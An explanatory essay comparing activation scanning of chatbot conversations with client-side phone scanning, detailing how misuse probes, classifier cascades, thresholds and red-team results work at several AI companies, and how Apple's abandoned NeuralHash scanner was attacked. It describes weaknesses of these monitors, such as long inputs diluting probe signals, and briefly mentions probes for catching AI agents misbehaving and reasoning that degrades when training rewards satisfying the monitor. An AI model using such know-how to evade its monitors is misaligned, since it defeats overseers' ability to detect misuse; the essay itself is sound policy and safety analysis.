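# Privacy and surveillance questions in scanning AI model activations for misuse

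## The two kinds of scanning being compared

Activation scanning monitors AI chatbots for misuse. The company that runs a chatbot (the provider) attaches a small classifier to the chatbot's language model. While the model answers a user, the classifier checks the numbers the model computes internally for signs that the user wants help with, say, a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Anthropic and Google have both run such classifiers on live traffic. Client-side scanning is an older and far more disputed idea. Software on a person's own phone or computer searches their photos or messages for forbidden material, usually before the device encrypts and sends them. Security researchers and internet organisations have argued against it for years, citing risks that range from hacking to political repression.

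Client-side scanning and activation scanning both automatically search the private material of everyone who uses a service, without suspecting anyone in particular, and both can have consequences for the person whose material they flag. Whether the objections to client-side scanning also apply to activation scanning depends on the details of how each works.

### One message to a chatbot

Suppose a user types "How do I reset the password on my router?" into a chatbot. The app encrypts the question before sending it over the internet, and the provider's servers decrypt it because the model needs the plain text. Software then splits the text into about ten tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for two models that anyone can download.

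The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a token's list using the tokens before it, so partway up the stack the numbers for "password" also carry information about the question the word appears in. These lists are the model's activations. The larger of the two OpenAI models has 36 layers and 2,880 numbers in each list. Counting one list per layer, one token yields 103,680 numbers and the router question yields about a million. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure until the reply is complete.

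Activations are by-products of this process. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes them as "intermediate computations—used, then discarded". A page of them would be meaningless to a human reader.

The text of a conversation lasts longer than the activations. According to heise online's *Confer*, conversations with the common chatbots are stored on the providers' servers without end-to-end encryption, so OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can read them if they need to. One exception is Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a server, and even the server's administrators cannot read the chats, according to TechRadar's *Signal’s founder is taking on ChatGPT*. Mainstream providers hold the readable text of both questions and replies, and they also hold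 the activations for at least as long as the model needs them.

### What a probe does

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and gives a score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind makes one. The developers collect example prompts and label each as harmful or harmless. They run the prompts through the language model and save the activations from one layer near the middle, which form a list of numbers for each token. Then they train the probe on those lists until its scores separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a list by a learned weight and adds up the results.

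The provider sets a threshold for the probe's score, and any score above it is a flag. The system can respond to a flag by stopping the reply or by passing the exchange to a slower, more careful check. A probe's detection target is the category its developers trained it to find, which for Kramár and colleagues was help with cyberattacks.

Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the language model has already computed. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at the AI company Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, compared with roughly 500 billion in the model it monitors, and it gives a new score at every token. In one example, the score starts near zero, climbs over 19 tokens of a user's request, and crosses the threshold while the model is still processing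 the user's text. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free software library, so a company doesn't have to build such a system from scratch. The library runs probes inside a working chatbot server and can abort a request before the next token appears.

A text classifier does a similar job from the words alone. It is often a second language model, which makes it expensive. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost. The two methods also make different mistakes. In an artificial test conversation from Alfano and colleagues, a user presented the permanent destruction of billing records as routine clean-up. The probe flagged the request, but a text classifier built on Kimi K3 did not. When the same researchers tested single requests without a long conversation around them, however, the text classifiers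 beat the probe at low false-alarm rates.

Activations are different from a model's written reasoning, though people loosely describe both as the model's thoughts. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The gpt-oss models, for instance, put it in an "analysis" channel, separate from the answer that the user sees. This reasoning is ordinary text that a person or a text classifier can read. Alfano and colleagues note that it can reveal misconduct that is harder to spot in a model's outputs, though the signal is imperfect and can get worse if training rewards a model for satisfying the monitor. The model computes activations for all of the text, including the user's words, its own written reasoning and the reply.

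Two facts about probes matter for the comparison with phone scanning. First, a probe outputs a score, not a verbal description of what the user wanted. (How much else the activations would reveal if a provider stored and studied them is a separate question.) Second, on an ordinary chatbot service, the activations come from text the provider already has, so a provider that can run a probe could also have read the conversation.

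### One photo on a phone

End-to-end encryption removes that second possibility. The keys that unscramble a message exist only on the devices of the people communicating (Internet Society, *Fact Sheet*, 2020). The core requirement is that the service provider cannot read the messages passing through its service (Tech Policy Press, *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*). WhatsApp and Signal carry messages between users in this way. A chatbot is different because the user is writing to the provider's own machine.

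Before end-to-end encryption spread, companies that carried or stored people's pictures scanned them on their own servers, and many still do where they can. The main method for images of child sexual abuse is hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. For pictures, companies use perceptual hashes, which stay the same or nearly the same when someone resizes or re-saves the image. An organisation with legal permission to hold the illegal images supplies a list of their hashes, so the company can check every upload against it without having to possess the images. According to *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026), one current database has more than 131 million entries. In the United States, reports of these images go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which received about 32 million reports in 2022 (Bhardwaj and Guthoff,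 2024).

None of this works on a server that sees only encrypted data. Governments had long been trying to get past strong encryption. Landau (2021), in *Bugs in Our Pockets*, traces the American efforts from the Clipper chip of the 1990s, a scheme in which two government agencies would have held split copies of the keys, through later demands for "exceptional access" to encrypted content. Client-side scanning avoids the dispute over keys by scanning a photo on the phone, where it has to be readable for its owner to see it. In Lawfare's *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning*, Paul Rosenzweig called this "going around" encryption. Supporters argue, in Landau's summary, that people with no illegal images on their phones have nothing to fear, because no information about them will leave the device.

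The best-documented design comes from Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), which Apple later abandoned. Under this design, an iPhone computes a photo's hash before uploading the photo to Apple's cloud storage. A slightly cropped or black-and-white copy would get the same hash. The phone compares the hash with a list of hashes of known abuse images, which it stores in unreadable form, then seals the result in an encrypted voucher and uploads it with the photo. Apple learns nothing about photos that don't match. If an account exceeds a set number of matches, Apple can open the matching vouchers. Staff then check them, and if the matches are real, Apple disables the account and sends a report to NCMEC.

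Some other designs would send the fingerprint to a remote server for comparison and leave only the photo on the phone. Others would replace the list with a trained classifier, which can pick out new images or text that nobody has catalogued. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), the long technical critique that Landau co-wrote and that shares its title with her article, treats both the list and the classifier as client-side scanning. A probe is much closer to the classifier. A hash match means that a photo is a particular known picture or a close copy of it. A high probe score is looser evidence, because it means only that a conversation resembles examples that somebody labelled harmful.

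| | Client-side scanning | Activation scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The user's own device | The provider's servers |
| What goes in | Photos, and in some proposals messages and other files | Numbers the model computes from the conversation |
| Who could read the content anyway | Under end-to-end encryption, only the people communicating | On most services, the user and the provider |
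| How it recognises its target | Usually a list of known images, sometimes a trained classifier | A trained classifier |
| What a flag can lead to | A blocked message, a human review, a report to an authority | A second check, a blocked reply or other action by the provider |

### When an objection carries over

The argument that activation scanning is wrong because client-side scanning is wrong is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the usual form: two things are alike in certain known respects, and one has a further feature, so the other has that feature or a similar one. Here the known similarity is that both involve bulk searching by machine, and the further feature is whatever makes client-side scanning objectionable.

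Arguments from analogy are never conclusive, and adding resemblances does little to strengthen them unless the resemblances bear on the conclusion. Cases from English and Scottish law illustrate this. In 1932 the House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a dead snail in it. The maker's carelessness could foreseeably hurt her, and she had no chance to examine the contents first. A court later applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair brought down a lift. The principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the chance to inspect mattered more than that resemblance.

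The philosopher Mary Hesse required that, in the original case of an analogy, the shared traits be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and that the new case not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Her rule is for science, and some objections to scanning concern rights, where the connection is a reason rather than a cause. Much the same test still applies. A concern about client-side scanning carries over to activation scanning only if the conditions that produce the concern are also present there.

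Chatbots' lack of end-to-end encryption defeats an objection to scanning only if the objection depends on encryption. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, argues that the fundamental objections to Apple's abandoned system go beyond security. If that is right, some of them could also apply to a service that never had end-to-end encryption. However, Monteiro is writing about the regulation of encryption, and Abelson and colleagues were writing about phones, so applying either work to activations requires further argument.

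Activation scanning may have faults that phone scanners don't, even if an objection to phone scanning doesn't apply to it. An objection that does apply may count just as heavily against text classifiers, in which case it is an objection to monitoring chatbot conversations at all and has little to do with activations.

The concerns to test are these:

- Location. Abelson and colleagues object that scanning on the device crosses from what people share into what they keep private, and that it gives attackers new ways in. They count any system intended as a private space as a "client", whatever the hardware, so a server does not automatically fall outside their objection.
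- Exposure, meaning what the scan reveals about a person, and whether a search by machine intrudes on someone when no human ever looks. The Internet Society adds that people who suspect a scan may censor themselves.
- Function creep, the spread of a system from the purpose that justified it to other purposes.
- State pressure on the company to search for more, to report users, or to hand over what it finds.
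- False accusations. A flag on innocent content is a false positive; it becomes a false accusation when somebody treats the user as a wrongdoer because of it.
- Transparency: whether users and outsiders can find out what the scan looks for, check that it looks for nothing else, and contest a decision that rests on it.

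## How a provider scans activations, from first score to human review

When a provider scans a chatbot's activations, a probe scores every token of a conversation. Exchanges with high scores usually go to a second automatic check, and the provider may then act on the result. AI companies have published a good deal about the scoring but much less about what they do with flagged exchanges.

### From a list of numbers to a score

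For the token at position $t$, a linear probe computes

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot x_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of activations for that token, and $w$ is a list with one learned weight for each activation. The dot between them means that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up. Adding the bias $b$, a single learned number that shifts every score by the same amount, gives the raw score $z$, or logit, which can be any number. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ uses the constant $e$, about 2.718, to convert the raw score to a number between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a large positive score becomes a number close to 1. The result, $p_t$, is an estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful, given everything up to token $t$.

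Suppose a model had only three activations per token, and training had produced the weights 1.5, 0.5 and −2 and a bias of −1. For a token with activations 2, −1 and 0.5, the products are 3, −0.5 and −1, which add up to 1.5. Adding the bias gives a raw score of 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.62. If the provider's threshold is 0.9, this score doesn't produce a flag. The raw score would have to exceed about 2.2.

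Real probes do the same sum with many more terms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's probe, which takes activations from every layer of the model because versions with fewer layers let more attacks through. A similar probe on the larger gpt-oss model would have 103,680 weights.

### Why one token shouldn't flag a conversation

Checking every token gives a probe many chances to make a mistake. Suppose its score wrongly crosses the threshold on one harmless token in 100,000, and that these errors are independent, which is unrealistic. A harmless 1,000-token conversation then has about a 1% chance of being flagged. The word "sarin" in a history essay might cause a false flag.

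During training, Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by averaging the raw scores of 16 neighbouring tokens before applying the sigmoid. If fifteen of those tokens have a raw score of −4 and one has a raw score of 6, the last would score 0.998 by itself, but the average is about −3.4, which gives a score of only 0.03. Sixteen tokens in a row at 3 would score 0.95, even though none of them reaches 6. In live use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight. This is slightly cruder, but the server has to carry only one number from each token to the next.

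Training raises a related problem, because the labels apply to whole exchanges while the probe has to score each token as it arrives. Two conversations might open with the same harmless words before one turns to weapons. Standard training would push the probe towards 0.5 on the shared opening, which is too high for a user who has done nothing wrong. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight in training to the tokens that score highest. The probe can then learn to score the opening low, and a very high score anywhere in a harmless conversation brings a large penalty.

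### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what its chatbot, Claude, may and may not help with. Anthropic generates artificial conversations from these rules and trains the classifiers on them to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version used text classifiers and added 23.7% to computing costs, according to Anthropic. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) then found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, while adding almost nothing to computing costs.

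The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published in January 2026 is a cascade, meaning that a cheap check on all traffic passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. It guards the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude writes its reply. If the score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier, which Anthropic made by further training a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The text classifier takes in the reply together with the user's words. The system then combines the two raw scores:

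$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

So the probe both selects conversations for a closer look and has slightly more than half the weight in the final decision. The text classifier can outweigh the probe, but only if its score is further from zero. For example, if the probe's raw score is 2 and the text classifier's is −3, the final score is −0.25, or a probability of 0.44.

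Combining the probe with a text classifier helps because the two make different mistakes. On a set of recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and the combination let fewer attacks through than either part alone. However, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which chemists and biologists are most likely to notice.

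From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow deployment", a term that normally means scoring live traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, which cleared more than 99% of what it received, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. On a hypothetical service with 100 million exchanges a day, 5.5 million would go to the text classifier and 50,000 would be flagged. Activation scanning in this form therefore includes scanning the text of some exchanges.

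Anthropic's public summary describes the 0.05% as refusals "on harmless queries", but in the paper it is the share of all queries that were refused. If some of the flagged users were seeking weapons, the false-positive rate is lower than 0.05%. Real weapons requests are so rare, though, that most flags could still be on innocent people.

The paper compares four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
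|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for the user's input and the reply | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then the probe and a text classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a great deal of compute, but its drop in refusals is less impressive than the 87% reported in Anthropic's post suggests. That figure compares the final system with the 0.38% refusal rate published for the original classifiers. Compared with the oldest design in the table, the final system refused about a third fewer queries, and both intermediate designs, which use no probe, refused fewer than it did.

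The vulnerability figures come from red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if an attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight. One success is too few to estimate a rate reliably. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four vulnerabilities, and finding one instead could easily be luck. It is safer to conclude that the probe cascade resists attacks about as well as the text classifiers it replaced, using a small fraction of the compute.

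### Google's probes and the trouble with long inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also writing in January 2026, tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is a harder target. Such a request can look much like one from someone defending a network, and somewhat like ordinary programming. Users of Gemini, Google's model, can also paste in entire code repositories, up to about a million tokens. Training probes on inputs that long is difficult because the saved activations don't fit in the chips' memory. When the researchers did it, training cost 22 times as much.

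They therefore looked for probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. The basic linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in the long test prompts because it averages its scores over the whole prompt. Averaging over a few neighbouring tokens is a good way to handle a stray token, but averaging over a whole repository dilutes nearly any signal. Relying on the highest-scoring tokens instead brought the false flags back, and one such design flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

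The design that Kramár and colleagues selected falls in between, taking weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest one. Trained without long prompts, it missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. But it missed 42% of a set of attacks generated by another AI model, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed 21%.

To set the threshold, the researchers counted a false flag on an ordinary prompt as ten times worse than a missed attack and 25 times worse than a false flag on a harmless security question. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that experts had chosen for their resemblance to attacks. This weighting is defensible for a product with a huge number of users, most of whom are not specialists. It also puts the burden of false flags mainly on security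 workers and students, and the provider made that choice for them.

Unlike Anthropic's, Google's experimental cascade has two thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lower one passes as harmless, and a prompt that scores above the upper one counts as harmful. Only the uncertain cases in between, about 8% in one version, go to a language model for a second check, so the people whose prompts score highest would not get one. Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash alone and gave a lower error rate, though the error bars overlap.

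It is unclear how much of this runs in the real Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "directly informed" Google's production deployment of probes against cyberattacks. That confirms that Google runs such probes on users' prompts, but not that the live version uses this design, these thresholds or this second check. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers from January 2026, goes further and lists both Google DeepMind and Anthropic as having deployed cascades that begin with a probe.

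### Reflection AI's probe for long sessions

The Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano and colleagues published in November 2026, is for AI agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Such a session can mix a lot of innocent work with one destructive command, so it helps to locate the harm. The researchers had a language model divide conversations into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and label each chunk harmful or harmless. The training set has more than a million labelled chunks.

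The probe takes 5,120 activations per token from one layer of Reflection's Beam model and condenses them to 64 numbers. It also updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token, so the score can reflect what happened much earlier in the session. Any score above the threshold flags the chunk that contains the token.

Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds so that at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations were flagged. At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in a separate test set, while a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. When the limit was 1%, the probe caught 65.0% and the text monitor caught 27.7%.

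Much of this large gap comes from counting chunks rather than whole conversations. The probe flagged 94.1% of harmful conversations at some point, and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%, so the two methods are nearly equal for a provider that only wants to know which users to look into. The probe is much better at locating the harm within a conversation, which matters a lot for a system that has to stop a reply halfway through.

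The false-flag rate also depends on whether you count conversations or chunks. On the test set, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations and 10.8% of harmless chunks. The second figure is higher mainly because the probe often flags harmless chunks in the same conversation as harmful ones. When the researchers looked at some of these chunks, many seemed to contain harmful content that the labelling had missed. In ordinary programming, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users, or about 18 sessions. Kimi K3 flagged one, although it scored whole sessions rather than individual tokens.

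With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on its own processor, in addition to the four that run the model, reduced the number of tokens the system could produce by 0.6%. When the probe shared those four, the loss was 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, though users would hardly notice either change.

Users lose some privacy before scanning starts, because developers want realistic examples to train on. More than half of the conversations in the Iris training set are what Alfano and colleagues call deployment data, which they found harder for the probe than the synthetic conversations. Google's harmless examples include random samples of real traffic with personal information removed. Anthropic avoids much of this by generating conversations from written rules, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to production traffic could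 produce better classifiers.

### Why scanning everyone is affordable

Since a probe reuses the model's activations, the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Using the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a text classifier would take about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

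This near-zero cost makes it practical to scan every token of every user. If scanning takes 23.7% of computing costs, a provider has a financial reason to be selective, perhaps by scanning only its most capable models or the riskiest subjects. Anthropic puts the cost of its new system, including the text classifier, at about 1%. At that price, a provider has little financial reason to exempt any user or to limit what it tries to detect.

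*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method for monitoring conversations without probes. The system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, and Claude writes a brief safety assessment of the conversation. This needs little extra computation because the system already holds the model's earlier computations in memory and Claude writes only a few extra tokens. Anyone who objects to probes because they make mass monitoring cheap should therefore object to this method too. Probes are faster, since they can produce a score before the reply exists.

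### What can follow a flag

Operators can set up the software to respond to a flag in almost any way. In Khatri's Undercurrent library, each probe returns a signal to continue, flag or abort. An operator can run a probe "inline", where it can stop the reply, or in the background, where it only observes. If an inline probe takes too long, a setting determines whether the reply goes ahead unchecked or stops. Background probes can write their results to a log file or send them to another server. The library comes with no trained probes, so the operator decides what to look for.

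The best-documented consequences at large providers are a second automatic check and a blocked reply, and Anthropic's cascade uses both. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document published with the model) describes activation classifiers that "can intervene to stop unsafe answers during generation" on two versions of the model, Sol and Terra. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it resume. OpenAI also reports that Sol's combined safeguards against cyber misuse block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Because these safeguards also get in the way of innocent users, users can retry a prompt on a less capable model.

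Alfano and colleagues suggest a gentler response for the Iris probe. When the probe flags a user's request, the system would steer the model towards a safe answer. If the model then refuses or offers harmless help, the score should drop and the conversation can continue.

For somebody flagged by mistake, these steps are annoying but probably short-lived. The later steps are more serious: storing the flag, showing the conversation to an employee, closing the account, and reporting the user to the police or another authority (referral). Apple published the whole sequence in advance for its iPhone scanner, which it later abandoned. Providers have mostly not published the equivalent for probes.

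**Storage.** Providers haven't disclosed whether they attach probe scores to stored conversations or keep any activations from live traffic. Blocking a reply doesn't technically require either, as Anthropic's single running number illustrates. Discarding the activations gives limited protection, because a provider that has the text and the model can compute them again. Alfano and colleagues obtained their training activations this way, by running recorded conversations through Beam. Undercurrent's logs leave out activation values, and by default it removes the prompt text when it sends results to another server. Those are sensible defaults for a library, but a provider doesn't have to follow them.

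**Human review.** Reviewing 50,000 flags a day at three minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 full-time staff, so a provider would have to select which flags people review. The self-assessments that Zhang and colleagues describe are designed to help with this selection, and include a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On the model Claude Fable 5, they caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger text classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic therefore has a documented route from automatic monitoring to a human reader, but it starts from Claude's written assessment rather than a probe.

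OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) comes closer to describing a full chain. The chain starts with activation probes ("layer 0"), followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. However, OpenAI built this system to catch its own AI agents misbehaving, and the traffic described is internal. Evidently a probe can be connected to a human reviewer, but it isn't public whether a flag on a customer's conversation can go through the same steps. If it can, the reviewer would have to read the conversation, which would be a big change for the customer.

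**Bans and referral.** Providers do act against users. Zhang and colleagues describe how Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used its programming tool, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organisations. They don't credit a probe with finding the campaign. OpenAI has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across many conversations, which it lists separately from its activation classifiers. Such patterns seem a more natural basis for closing an account than one high score. Cunningham and colleagues name only escalation and refusal as consequences of a probe's flag, and Kramár and colleagues refer only to "a misuse mitigation".

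It is not publicly known whether a probe's score has ever contributed to a ban or a referral. An interpretability researcher notes in *Rogue AI agents* that even businesses that buy access to a closed model generally can't see its activations and have to trust the provider with them. A user who lost an account would have little chance of finding out whether a probe had contributed.

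## The case for and against scanning on the user's device

### Apple's plan and its withdrawal

Apple announced its iPhone scanner in August 2021. It would check only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, so anyone who turned that service off would avoid it. A program called NeuralHash would compute the hashes, and a cryptographic method called private set intersection would compare them with the list of known abuse images without revealing the result to the phone or its owner. With each photo, the phone would upload a voucher containing the result and a low-resolution copy of the photo.

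As Apple described it, each voucher has two layers of encryption. The outer layer opens on Apple's servers only if the photo matches the list, and each matching voucher gives Apple one share of the key to the inner layer. The usual way to split a key like this uses geometry. Two points fix a straight line, and more complicated curves need more points, so a designer can hide the key in a curve that takes 30 points to fix. With only 29 matches, Apple couldn't work out the key, because many such curves pass through the same 29 points. The phone also adds dummy vouchers so that Apple can't count the matches of anyone below the threshold.

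In a *Security Threat Model Review* from the same month, Apple (2021) put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. The company had compared 100 million ordinary photos with the list and found three false matches. About 500,000 pornographic images of adults produced none. To be cautious, Apple assumed a much worse rate of one false match per million photos. (It called this a margin of two orders of magnitude, but it is about 33 times.) If an account has $N$ photos, each with an independent chance $p$ of a false match, the expected number of false matches is $\lambda = Np$, and

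$$P(\text{30 or more false matches}) \approx \sum_{k=30}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k}}{k!}$$

For an account with five million photos, $\lambda$ is 5 and the probability is about 3 in 100 trillion, so Apple's arithmetic is correct given its assumptions. The weak assumption is that false matches are independent, because an attacker can create them on purpose. According to OSnews, image forensics specialist Neal Krawetz rejected the one-in-a-trillion figure and complained that Apple hadn't published enough for anyone to confirm the implementation.

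The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, joined more than 90 other organisations in a letter urging Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to stop. They feared that governments would use the system to censor lawful speech. Apple made some concessions within weeks. According to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material), Apple promised to flag only images that organisations in more than one country had supplied, and announced the threshold of 30.

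Programmers had meanwhile found a version of NeuralHash already present on iPhones. They extracted it in barely two weeks, Abelson and colleagues report, and within 48 hours of its publication others had made harmless pictures whose hashes matched chosen targets. Fortune (2021) reported in early September that Apple was delaying the launch. The company dropped the plan in December 2022, saying in a statement that Gizmodo reprinted, "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data".

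### The supporters' case

Child protection groups thought Apple's original plan was right. Sarah Gardner, who runs the Heat Initiative, a child safety campaign, asked Apple to honour that plan in an email to Tim Cook, *Detect CSAM in iCloud* (Gardner, 2023). She argued mainly that survivors of abuse have privacy too, and that detecting images of their abuse respects it. She also denied that Apple had to choose between user privacy and child safety, since its own design had promised both.

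The best-known defence of client-side scanning from inside government is *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, published in July 2022 by Ian Levy of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Crispin Robinson of its parent agency, GCHQ. They argued that the debate had focused on offenders who share known images, although online abuse takes several forms that need different techniques. They found no reason why client-side scanning couldn't be safe in many of these situations, but accepted that it needed more work.

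Supporters make their strongest case when they compare on-device scanning with the alternatives. A society that wants to find abuse images in end-to-end encrypted messages has to limit encryption, scan on the device, or rely on other evidence such as user reports. Apple argued that its design was also more private than ordinary cloud scanning, because the company would learn only about accounts with a collection of known images. That is a real advantage over cloud scanning, where a server processes readable copies of everything.

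The claim that scanning helps children also has official support. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), a law that lets some companies scan messages, states that voluntary scanning plays a valuable role in identifying and rescuing victims. Its preamble adds that images can circulate for years and harm the victims again. But this evidence comes from scanning on servers, and a phone scanner might find less.

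### The case against, in six premises

*Bugs in Our Pockets*, which first appeared in 2021 and in a journal in 2024, is the most thorough reply. Its 14 authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of public-key cryptography. They don't present their argument as a numbered list, but its main steps come to this:

1. The scan searches everyone, without suspicion.
2. It searches a place where users had a promise that nobody would look.
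3. Whoever controls the scanner can change its targets without users noticing.
4. States will therefore demand new targets.
5. At this scale, even rare errors harm many innocent people.
6. Determined offenders can evade the scan, so the benefit is small.

European law permits an intrusion on basic rights only if it is necessary and proportionate. Abelson and colleagues conclude that nobody can reasonably claim client-side scanning meets this standard.

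#### Searching everyone

A scanner on every phone searches people whom no one suspects of anything. Abelson and colleagues object partly on economic grounds, arguing that democracies protect people from their governments by making searches expensive. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, so the police had to choose their targets, but a scanner already on every phone removes that limit.

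Supporters reply that a search barely intrudes if it reveals nothing about innocent people, and Apple's cryptography makes this argument much stronger than it would be for an ordinary server scanner. But even the EU law that permits scanning describes it as interfering with the privacy of all users, including the innocent. So scanning does interfere with users' privacy, and the disagreement is about how much that matters when the system reports nothing about nearly everyone.

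#### Searching a private place

A photo on a phone differs from a photo on a website because the owner may not have shared it with anybody. Abelson and colleagues argue that a scanner able to read files that would never leave the phone removes the boundary between private and shared files. Landau, a coauthor, compares this with a fear that Justice Louis Brandeis expressed in a 1928 dissent on wiretapping, that governments might one day reproduce a person's papers in court without taking them from the drawer.

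Scanning on the user's device also gives attackers new opportunities. From 2009, China required all new PCs to carry software called Green Dam. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. A bug in it let any website that a user visited take control of the PC.

Apple's best answer is that its scanner would check only photos that the owner was about to send to Apple anyway. It would run as part of the upload, without free access to the rest of the phone. Abelson and colleagues accept that this makes a Green Dam-style takeover much less likely. Users would still have to trust Apple to keep that limit, because a software update could remove it. The premise therefore seems strong against scanners built into an operating system or an encrypted messenger, but weaker against Apple's.

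#### Changing the targets

Users can't inspect the target images, because possessing them is a crime. Someone could exploit this secrecy to add a political photo's hash to the target list without submitting the photo itself. Abelson and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter an abuse image until its hash matched the political photo's, then submit the altered image as ordinary evidence. A trained classifier can also hide extra targets, and researchers have since built a scanner with a hidden second purpose.

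Apple had planned safeguards against a corrupted list. A hash would enter the list only if child safety organisations under two different governments had both supplied it. Every iPhone would carry the same list, and Apple would publish its fingerprint so that users could confirm they had the standard version. Outside auditors could check how Apple had assembled the list. A reviewer would also recognise that thirty photos of a protest weren't child abuse, so corrupting the list would achieve little without also corrupting the reviewers.

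These are serious protections, and better than what the public gets from most server scanning, where outsiders see little of what goes into the target list. Ross Anderson, who co-wrote *Bugs in Our Pockets*, wrote that Apple's proposal was probably about the best anyone could do, but he still didn't think a rational person should trust it. The protections last only as long as Apple enforces them, and governments can collude. The paper asks what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together.

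#### Demands from states

Apple promised to refuse every request to add other material. Its critics doubted it could keep the promise because it had already moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company and removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. Anderson expected the demands to start with a cause nobody would want to oppose, such as missing children. After that, he expected China to ask who had photos of the Dalai Lama and copyright lawyers to go to court.

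By August 2023 Apple was making much the same argument. In its reply to Gardner, it warned that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", and that building the technology for one government could mean building versions for others.

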